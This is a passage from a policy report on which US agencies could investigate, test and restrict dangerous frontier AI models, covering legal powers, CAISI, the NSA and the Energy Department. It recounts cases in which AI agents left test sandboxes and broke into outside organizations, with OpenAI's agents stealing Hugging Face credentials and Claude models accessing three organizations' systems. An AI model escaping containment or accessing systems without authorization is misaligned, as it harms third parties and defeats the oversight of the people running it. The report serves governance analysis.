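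The emergency powers belong to the president. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, but it is doubtful whether a data center counts as such a facility. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is poorly suited to an incident involving an American company's model, because it requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad and covers only property in which foreigners have an interest. Police and federal agents may enter a building without a warrant if lives are in immediate danger, and they might then be able to disconnect a machine, but this exception ends when the emergency does.

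So the federal government has no clear power to shut down a model already running inside a private company. Its separate powers over exports and releases only control who receives a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for answers.

Most of the dates come from the companies. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the intruders five days later, and in August it published a technical report with a detailed chronology. Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries a Reuters investigation, is the main source on the FBI.

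| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool at OpenAI flags suspicious activity linked to a hacking test; on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and contains the intrusion early in the week of July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has reported it to law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
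| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the companies realize that they are investigating the same incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Nobody has published the exact date Hugging Face alerted the FBI. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company did so before OpenAI contacted it about the hack. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story had "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Reuters also reported that the companies first communicated around July 20. This fits OpenAI's chronology if Reuters' sources were not counting the customer inquiry of July 17, when OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

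For about a week, then, anyone investigating would have been looking for the wrong kind of culprit. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that many experts Bailey had consulted assumed a foreign government was testing the company's defenses. The two companies traced the attack to OpenAI by comparing evidence. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognized two of them as credentials it had replaced after the attack. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server. A federal investigator who had seen that name might have called OpenAI sooner, but it is not publicly known whether the FBI had it.

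Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems by closing the flaws and rebuilding the affected machines. The agents remained active inside OpenAI's network until July 19, when OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI reported shutting down every workload that used the model family by July 23. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down one more version it had since found. A court order issued on July 20 would probably have depended on the same employees to find all the copies.

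### Who investigated

The FBI declined to comment to Reuters, which could not establish whether the bureau had opened a formal investigation. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI was still declining to comment on July 23. CISA is not publicly known to have assisted either company. The lack of public confirmation is weak evidence of inaction, because the FBI seldom confirms open cases and CISA can help a victim without announcing it. But OpenAI named no US federal agency in its July disclosure or its later account of the initial response, although it named several private organizations in them.

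Private organizations carried out the publicly known investigations. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists, and OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models had done. OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts assisting the company's outside lawyers. Companies commonly use this arrangement to keep such work confidential if someone later sues or subpoenas them. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behavior.

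METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, before that period. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting its agents' use of accounts in late May to the July intrusion, and it may be right. A federal investigator with a subpoena could have chosen which dates to examine and checked for a connection.

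Hugging Face, the victim, also had trouble analyzing the evidence. It wanted to use commercial frontier models to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack commands it submitted. It turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. It finished in hours and said the work would usually take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models through a program for trusted security users. Federal responders would need similar access, or a capable model of their own, before the next incident.

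*CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance*, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, also drew lessons for corporate security chiefs. It is the sort of warning CISA issues in its alerts.

In public, state officials went further than federal investigators. In August, after a coalition of states had written a letter, Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation (Deccan Chronicle, *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena the same week. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

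Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, opened an inquiry and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless". He complained that the company's report "redacted many important details". CyberScoop reported that Hawley asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions by October 1. A Senate subcommittee can obtain documents and public testimony, but it cannot bring charges.

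### Whether anyone committed a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, fits poorly with a break-in that no human planned. Its central offenses require somebody to access a computer intentionally and without authorization, or to send code intending to cause damage. OpenAI intended its agents to hack only practice problems inside a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Prosecutors could still bring a case without Hugging Face's support.

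Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, think there is a plausible case. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to a provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could amount to recklessness.

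Recklessness in this provision applies to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the access, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. The lawyers' two precedents don't remove this difficulty, because the access was intended in both. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-spreading program had caused far more damage than he expected, but he had written it to enter other people's computers. In a 2021 case, systems in some customers' cars malfunctioned after Porsche sent the cars a software update. Porsche did not want the malfunction, but it meant to reach the cars.

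A ruling on August 4, 2026 complicates the matter further. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's website for Perplexity's users. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA and lifted an order against Perplexity. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," and held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the ruling may give developers some protection.

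That protection may not extend to a developer testing its own agent. If an agent is a tool and its user does the accessing, then in OpenAI's test the user was OpenAI. The court also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site. Even if a court decided that OpenAI had "accessed" Hugging Face, the prosecutor would still have to show that it did so intentionally. Law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

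What employees knew beforehand is likely to matter most. If they had seen an agent breaking into strangers' computers and let it continue, a jury could more easily infer that they intended the result. One OpenAI team had noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May, and on-call staff let the test run on after the June 27 alert. But OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of what the earlier team had seen, and that nobody connected the agents to Hugging Face until July 20. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* points out that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Courts differ on how far prosecutors can combine what separate employees knew.

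President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, tells the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Only Congress can change what prosecutors must prove in those cases. Cohen and her colleagues advise companies to document each decision to weaken a safeguard, since a recorded risk analysis can be a good defense. Federal investigators would also request those documents early in an investigation.

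The intent requirement affects investigations long before trial. When Hugging Face first called law enforcement, an unknown intruder had stolen its credentials and copied its data, so a judge would probably have easily found probable cause for a warrant. After July 21, a defense lawyer could argue that the intrusion was an accident and not a crime. The FBI's power to compel evidence may therefore weaken just as it becomes clear that an AI agent acted alone. A grand jury subpoena would hold up better, because the Supreme Court allows grand juries to investigate just to assure themselves that nobody broke the law.

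### Later break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Anthropic disclosed this on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company blamed a misconfiguration that had left test environments connected to the internet. Valverde's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its hacking tests and notified the organizations. Meta disclosed similar break-ins.

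Hugging Face discovered its intruder and called law enforcement before the developer knew. Two of Anthropic's three victims, however, noticed nothing until Anthropic told them about the break-ins, so they had no earlier reason to call the FBI. An investigation could begin only if they or Anthropic went to the bureau afterward, and it is not publicly known whether anyone did.

The visa applications to the State Department and the false tip to the Philadelphia police also affected government bodies. Both are clearly control incidents, but neither is an obvious case of hacking, because filling in a public form or sending a tip requires no break-in. Federal laws against false statements also depend on what a person knew. There is no public confirmation that a criminal investigation followed either episode or Anthropic's July disclosures. The known federal response was the White House's demand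 for prompt reports and the voluntary key practices of October.

### CISA's staff and leadership

CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025. By May 31 it had 2,540, according to the Department of Homeland Security's plan for a government shutdown. Over the whole year it lost about a third of its workforce through buyouts, resignations, layoffs and transfers. The shutdown plan called for keeping only 889 people at work if funding lapsed, as it did that October.

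CISA's leadership was also temporary. Jen Easterly, the last Senate-confirmed director, left in January 2025. Bridget Bean then served as acting director until May, when Madhu Gottumukkala took over, and Nick Andersen replaced him in February 2026. President Trump nominated Sean Plankey for the permanent job in March 2025, but the Senate did not vote on him that year. CISA also lost AI expertise when Lisa Einstein, named its first chief artificial intelligence officer in August 2024, left early in 2025.

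The best evidence that the cuts did damage comes from CISA itself. In a November 2025 memo to staff, acting director Gottumukkala wrote that a vacancy rate of about 40% in key mission areas had hampered the agency, and he announced plans to hire in 2026. He had little reason to exaggerate the harm done by his own administration's cuts, although seeking more staff gave him some.

Other evidence suggests that CISA still has capacity. It issued an emergency directive about flaws in Cisco firewalls in September 2025, and another about F5 networking equipment in October, two weeks into the shutdown. In 2026 it helped write the key practices and revised its reporting form. But helping victims takes more people than writing a directive, because CISA has to send specialists to each victim, possibly for weeks. If the same agents had broken into 40 companies at once, CISA would have had to choose which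 to help.

The Hugging Face case is little evidence of whether the cuts hurt CISA's response, because there is no public record of the company asking CISA for help. Hugging Face also had advantages few victims share. It employs AI specialists, has its own computing power and could run a large model to read the attacker's logs. A small hospital supplier would need much more help from CISA.

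## Testing a dangerous capability: CAISI, the NSA, the Pentagon and the Energy Department laboratories

When a developer or outside researcher fears that a model has a dangerous capability, officials first have to establish whether it does. There is no crime for the FBI to investigate or victim for CISA to help, and the best agency to test the model depends on the danger. The NSA has the strongest claim to test hacking ability, and the Energy Department has the strongest claim to test knowledge of nuclear weapons. For chemical and biological weapons, CAISI can do the unclassified testing, but no agency clearly leads the classified testing.

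| Danger | Who led under the October 2024 memorandum | Position since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) for unclassified tests, NSA for classified ones | NSA director decides which models are "covered"; CAISI still tests under its own agreements |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Energy Department in practice, with no explicit public assignment |
| Chemical | AI Safety Institute for unclassified tests; joint planning for classified ones | CAISI for unclassified tests; no clear lead for classified ones |
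| Biological | Same as chemical | Same as chemical, and the health agencies have a claim too |

### The 2024 division of testing and its repeal

President Biden settled most of these questions in October 2024 with the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25). He made the AI Safety Institute the main federal contact for developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and the ability to act autonomously. The Energy Department led on nuclear risk. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up hacking operations.

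Biden also required any agency that tested a model to give the institute its results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was responsible for telling the developer and recommending fixes. It also had to report to the president at least once a year on the test results and whether the fixes had worked.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump repealed NSM-25 and its associated guidance and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the new memorandum a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

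NSPM-11 replaces only part of what it repealed. It deals mainly with how military and intelligence agencies buy, use and secure AI, and its public text does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, but not to the secretaries of Commerce or Health and Human Services. It defines "AI incident response" as dealing with AI systems that malfunction, lose data or come under attack, which excludes a model that is dangerous because it works properly. The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, so the president may have reassigned some of the testing in secret.

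The repeal removed duties, but the agencies keep any tests they had already built and any powers Congress has given them. An NSA analyst who finds that a model is alarmingly good at hacking can still tell CAISI, but public documents no longer contain the instruction to do so within 30 days or the rule about who then tells the developer.

### Cyber: the June 2026 order and the NSA

A finding about hacking has the clearest route. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 three days before NSPM-11. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tasks that measures how well a model can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

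The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others at the Pentagon. The Commerce Department isn't on this list, but the order requires the agencies designing the benchmark to consult it through the director of NIST. CAISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2024, but under the order it can comment on the test only through its parent agency and isn't guaranteed a say in the result.

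A designation alone does not oblige a developer to do anything. The order directed the same agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

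The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license or permit for new models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. A developer that sells to the government or worries about export controls might reasonably hesitate to decline.

The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The companies at an August meeting accepted it, Fortune (2026) reports, but the public still doesn't know its thresholds or who the trusted partners are. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce the key documents, according to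 The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that it covers closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither condition clearly. The government would store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log all access. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models. A month later, people in the industry told Axios they still did not know who would have access to their models or review them.

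The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. If researchers discovered that a new open model could break into banks' computer systems, the 30-day review would not apply, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. CAISI could still test the model, as it has tested foreign models such as China's DeepSeek V4. Under NSPM-11, the Director of National Intelligence must make foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection and analysis.

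Testing may also come too late, because officials encouraged companies to share models that were as close as possible to public release, instead of early versions. This saves testers from examining a model that will soon change, but a developer may run a dangerous model internally for months before release. OpenAI was still training the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so a review shortly before release would not have prevented the break-in.

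The NSA is well equipped for its current work. Horizon describes its cyber talent as among the deepest in government, and the NSA center already works with CAISI on evaluations. NSPM-11 gave the agency, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. These methods are mainly for systems the government uses, but they could also help with a commercial model, since a test of whether an AI system obeys its operator is useful wherever the system runs.

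The agency is also reorganizing. General Joshua Rudd, its director, announced in September that five "mission centers", including one for AI, would replace its directorates. The NSA center has been part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the agency's main office for working with companies. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that this office's future was unclear. Rudd and his deputy know the speed of the change will "break things", according to a current and a former official. The new centers should be fully working by January 2027. Until then, a developer with an urgent finding may have some trouble working out whom to call.

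In one real case involving a danger to computer security, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA spoke for the government. On December 2, 2026, they announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The June order gives these three offices the largest cyber roles after the Treasury's. Neither CAISI nor NIST signed the statement, although NIST writes the federal standards for cryptography. NIST may well have helped in private.

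### CAISI's agreements, tests and troubles

CAISI depends on developers' consent to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the new agreements, the companies would hand over models before deployment so that government scientists could check them for security risks, from cyberattacks to military misuse. Within days, the announcement was gone from the government's website. Reuters, in a story carried by ARY News as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found no explanation for the deletion.

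Two published tests from late 2024 show fairly well how the center works. The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, using early access provided by the developers. The testers asked the models questions, gave them tasks to carry out with software tools, and had specialists probe them by hand.

Hacking is comparatively easy to score. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so the result is a clear pass or fail. The American testers gave o1 40 public challenges, and it solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Both scores are now far out of date, but officials still need this kind of comparison to tell whether a new model would let criminals do more than they already could with last year's.

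Testers also have to decide whether to examine a model with its safeguards on or off. Testing with safeguards on shows how the model behaves for an ordinary customer. Testing with them off shows what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or getting around the safeguards. If a model refuses to discuss a nerve agent, only a test with the safeguards off can show whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking the answer.

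Testing also helps the developer. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web for its user. An intruder who combined them with another attack could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company wanted them fixed, so no agency had to order it to act.

The center does this on about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Since then, the director of NIST has run both NIST and CAISI, while the White House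 has drawn some of the center's senior staff closer to its own offices.

In June 2026 the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while officials carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI was expected to continue testing and to share results inside the government. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and CAISI was still not publishing in November.

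Some results should reasonably stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help the next attacker. But the 2024 reports gave scores and comparisons without instructions. Without at least that much information, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found a model safe, found a problem that the developer fixed, or never tested it. In September, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check that they are policing themselves.

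### Nuclear and radiological weapons

A finding about nuclear weapons would go to the Energy Department almost regardless of any presidential memorandum. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, unless the government declassifies it. Testers without clearances therefore can't write a good test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, because they may not know the right answers. If a model gave a right answer, the transcript might be secret.

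The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration oversees the three weapons laboratories, where cleared physicists can judge whether an answer would help a bomb maker. Anthropic began working with the agency in 2024 to test its Claude models for nuclear knowledge. In 2025 they announced a classifier that screens conversations for dangerous nuclear questions. It sorted 96% of test conversations correctly. According to Horizon, national laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

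NSM-25 had called for the department to develop automated tests, a way for experts to question a model directly, and legal and technical arrangements for moving a company's model quickly into a classified facility. The department had to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It also had to try modifying the model where appropriate, because a foreign weapons program that obtained the weights could retrain them on its own data.

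Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, require much less secret knowledge than nuclear weapons. NSM-25 still grouped the two together, and the Energy Department has the relevant expertise.

Neither of the June 2026 documents renewed these instructions. Executive Order 14409 gives the Energy Department no task at all. NSPM-11 gives it several, including:

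- helping to plan secure computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security uses, if Congress provides the money
- helping willing companies protect their models from theft
- applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, the department's program of AI for science

A test range could eventually become a good place to examine a dangerous commercial model, but the memorandum does not require the department to use it for that. The Energy Department still has the staff, the facilities and the statutory control over nuclear secrets, but it no longer has a public deadline for producing test results or a public rule about who gives them to the developer.

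### Chemical and biological weapons

More agencies have relevant expertise in biology than in any other field, and their roles are less settled. At least five parts of the government have a claim to check whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon:

- CAISI, whose 2025 mandate includes biological risks, has contacts at the developers and experience of testing models.
- The Energy Department's laboratories have biologists, chemists and classified computers. Los Alamos began studying with OpenAI in 2024 how far a model could help people with laboratory work.
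- The Department of Homeland Security has a high-containment biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick and a center for chemical threats at Aberdeen Proving Ground, both in Maryland.
- The Pentagon has an Army infectious disease institute and an Army chemical and biological center at the same two bases, as well as an agency that specializes in weapons of mass destruction.
- The Department of Health and Human Services includes the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It would lead the medical response if somebody released a pathogen.

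In 2024 the White House asked Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute to agree on a roadmap for classified tests within 210 days, in consultation with the Pentagon, rather than picking one agency to run them. It also told the Energy Department to set up a pilot project within 270 days. Those deadlines fell in May and July 2025. There is no public sign of whether the agencies met them, and the instruction lapsed with the June 2026 repeal. The health department had only a supporting role in 2024 and has none in the public text of either 2026 document.

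The choice of tester matters more in biology than in hacking because testing is harder. A model can score well on questions about viruses and still be little help to someone doing laboratory work. An "uplift" study is more convincing because it compares novices who attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help to novices who have only ordinary resources such as the internet. Such a study takes weeks or months, and participants work with harmless organisms for safety, so experts still have to judge whether the results would apply to dangerous ones.

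Secret government tests of how well an AI model can design a biological weapon might also look to a rival state like a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans states from developing such weapons. NSM-25 called for safeguards so that nobody misconstrued the tests as "offensive capability development". This is an argument for putting a civilian agency visibly in charge, even if military scientists do some of the work.

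Suppose a developer's researchers find in December 2026 that an unreleased model can coach biology students through most of the steps for producing a dangerous virus. If the developer has an agreement with CAISI, it would probably call CAISI first. CAISI could repeat the unclassified tests within days and compare the model with earlier ones. To learn whether the model's advice matched classified knowledge about weapons, CAISI would need help from a cleared laboratory belonging to the Energy Department, Homeland Security or the Pentagon. No public document requires any of these three departments to respond by a particular date or specifies which one decides if they disagree.

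The June order might not help with a dangerous biological capability. Its benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that was highly capable in virology but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order. The framework's reported wording, "national security risks", might be broad enough to include biology, but people outside the briefings cannot check this.

Public evidence suggests that CAISI would probably be the first to receive a finding about a dangerous biological capability, and that it is the most plausible coordinator of the unclassified work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested in mid-2025 that the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could evaluate chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to Horizon. That left the choice open, and the administration may have to make it quickly. Dean Ball,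 a former White House AI adviser, expects AI in biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, although Horizon notes that many people are skeptical.

### The TRAINS task force

These agencies already have a joint body, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The AI Safety Institute founded it on November 20, 2024, and chaired it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members were the Pentagon, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health.

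The members agreed to develop tests and assess risks together, and to run red-teaming exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. TRAINS kept growing after the institute became CAISI, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

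For the virus example, TRAINS is close to what the government needs. CAISI could use it to find a cleared biologist at a national laboratory, a health official who knows the pathogen, and someone at the NSA who could move the model safely. But TRAINS is a forum for cooperation. Its founding announcement gives the chair no authority to order a member to run a test, so a laboratory with other priorities could decline.

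The standing of TRAINS since June 2026 is also uncertain. The same announcement presented it as a way to carry out NSM-25, which Trump repealed a month after NIST last updated the page. The agencies can meet without a presidential memorandum, so TRAINS may be working as before. With no permanent director at CAISI and no published results, outsiders can't easily tell.

### What the Pentagon could do beyond the NSA

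The Pentagon would lead the response if the dangerous model were running on Pentagon networks, where the department already manages cyber incidents. NSPM-11 also makes the department responsible for ensuring that the AI it uses is reliable and controllable. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads AI adoption, could stop using a model, retest it or move a unit to a competitor's product.

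NSPM-11 could make such an incident harder for the developer to handle. It requires the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to stop a supplier from switching off a weapon or an intelligence tool during a crisis. But if a developer discovered that a model had begun deceiving its users, it might be able to withdraw the model from every private customer immediately and still need permission to change the military's copy. The Pentagon would then decide, and how well it decided would depend on how much the developer told it.

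The department can also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. This gives the department some influence over developers that sell to the military but very little over others.

Outside its own networks, the Pentagon would mostly support other agencies. Its research agency, DARPA, funds work on making AI systems robust and controllable, and Army scientists could help judge a chemical or biological finding. If someone were about to use a chemical or biological weapon, the attorney general could ask the Secretary of Defense for military help under a federal statute for such emergencies, but a worrying test result would not be enough to invoke it.

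Cyber Command, which General Rudd also leads, would matter if a foreign government or criminal group used a frontier model to attack the United States from abroad. It can disrupt computers overseas, as it reportedly did in 2020 against TrickBot, a large network of hijacked machines. Federal law restricts using troops for domestic law enforcement, so a runaway agent on an American company's servers would remain mainly the Justice Department's responsibility. This arrangement is most likely to change through the reporting process that the White House's task force asked Under Secretary Emil Michael to design. If developers report to the Pentagon first, its officials may end up choosing who does the testing simply because they were told first.

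### An intelligence agency or a civilian tester

The case for testing at the NSA is mainly practical. Its staff know how foreign hackers work, so they can judge whether a model's methods are new or just known methods carried out quickly. They also have clearances and secure computers, which help protect unreleased models from spies. Keeping the questions secret makes the test better, because published questions end up in developers' training data and a model can then score well from memory. CAISI, with a budget of $10 million a year, could not reproduce all this soon.

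The NSA has a conflict of interest, however. It defends American computers but also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both. For years the agency kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used for spying. In 2017 someone leaked its tool for exploiting the flaw, and weeks later the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. If the NSA tests models, it will see more such flaws and have the same reasons to keep a few of them secret.

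Another worry is how much discretion the order gives the NSA's director. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that the final decision on covered models rests with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order overall but, in an interview published by PBS, called this much discretion a "dangerous precedent". The order also has the government share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company may therefore learn that its model is covered without learning why, which would make the decision hard to challenge and the problem hard to fix.

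OpenAI is the best-known advocate of a civilian tester. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations, and OpenAI has asked for more money and support for CAISI. A civilian center can publish, work openly with foreign partners, and cover biology and autonomy as well as hacking, and it has no military customer to serve. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, after the company refused to allow the use of its technology for "any lawful purpose". A developer in a dispute like that might reasonably be reluctant to give its next model to an agency in the same department.

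OpenAI's preference should be treated with some caution, because a company has reasons to favor an examiner that is small, friendly and unable to compel it. But people who don't sell AI models have reached similar conclusions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, backs voluntary testing through CAISI and cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. Under that proposal, developers would share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would require no new law. The institute mainly fears that whichever administration inherited a compulsory checkpoint would use it as a political tool.

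In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues that the power of AI systems is growing faster than anyone's ability to check them. He proposes public, standardized tests whose results other people can interpret. Such tests would suit many questions about reliability but would work less well for weapons, because a public test on making nerve agents would teach people how to make them.

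The two kinds of tester complement each other more than the dispute suggests. Secret cyber tests belong at the NSA or a very similar agency. The NSA's advantages largely disappear when the test concerns a biological virus, and it was never the obvious agency to explain results to the public. NSM-25 divided the work roughly this way and required the testers to share results. The June 2026 documents strengthened the NSA's part and left out the rest of that arrangement.

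They also left testing voluntary. Just Security calls the cyber benchmark a sturdy foundation for reviewing frontier models but says the administration undermined it by refusing to make it binding. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with mandatory review by the NSA, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The NSA would still have to borrow biologists from another agency to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

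## Acting on a finding: who can restrict a model, order fixes or warn the public

Once testers confirm that a model is dangerous, the government has more power over the threatened computers than over the model itself. CISA can make civilian agencies disconnect a vulnerable product within a day. No agency has clear authority to stop an American developer from providing a model to American customers. The nearest substitute is export control law, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

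The speeds in this table are rough estimates, partly based on past cases.

| Action | Who can take it, and on what basis | Whom it binds | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or stage a release | The White House and the agencies named in Executive Order 14409, by request | Nobody | Days, if the developer agrees |
| Limit foreign access | Commerce, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The company that receives the order | Same day |
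| Order civilian federal systems patched | CISA, under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 | Civilian agencies | About a day in an emergency |
| Order classified and military systems patched | The NSA's director, as National Manager for these systems | The agencies that own them | Hours to days |
| Order private infrastructure secured | Sector regulators, under their own statutes | Companies in some sectors | Days to weeks |
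| Warn infrastructure operators | CISA, the NSA, the FBI and sector agencies such as the Treasury | Nobody | Hours |
| Warn the public | Any agency | Nobody | Hours, once officials agree on what to reveal |

### Powers over a model

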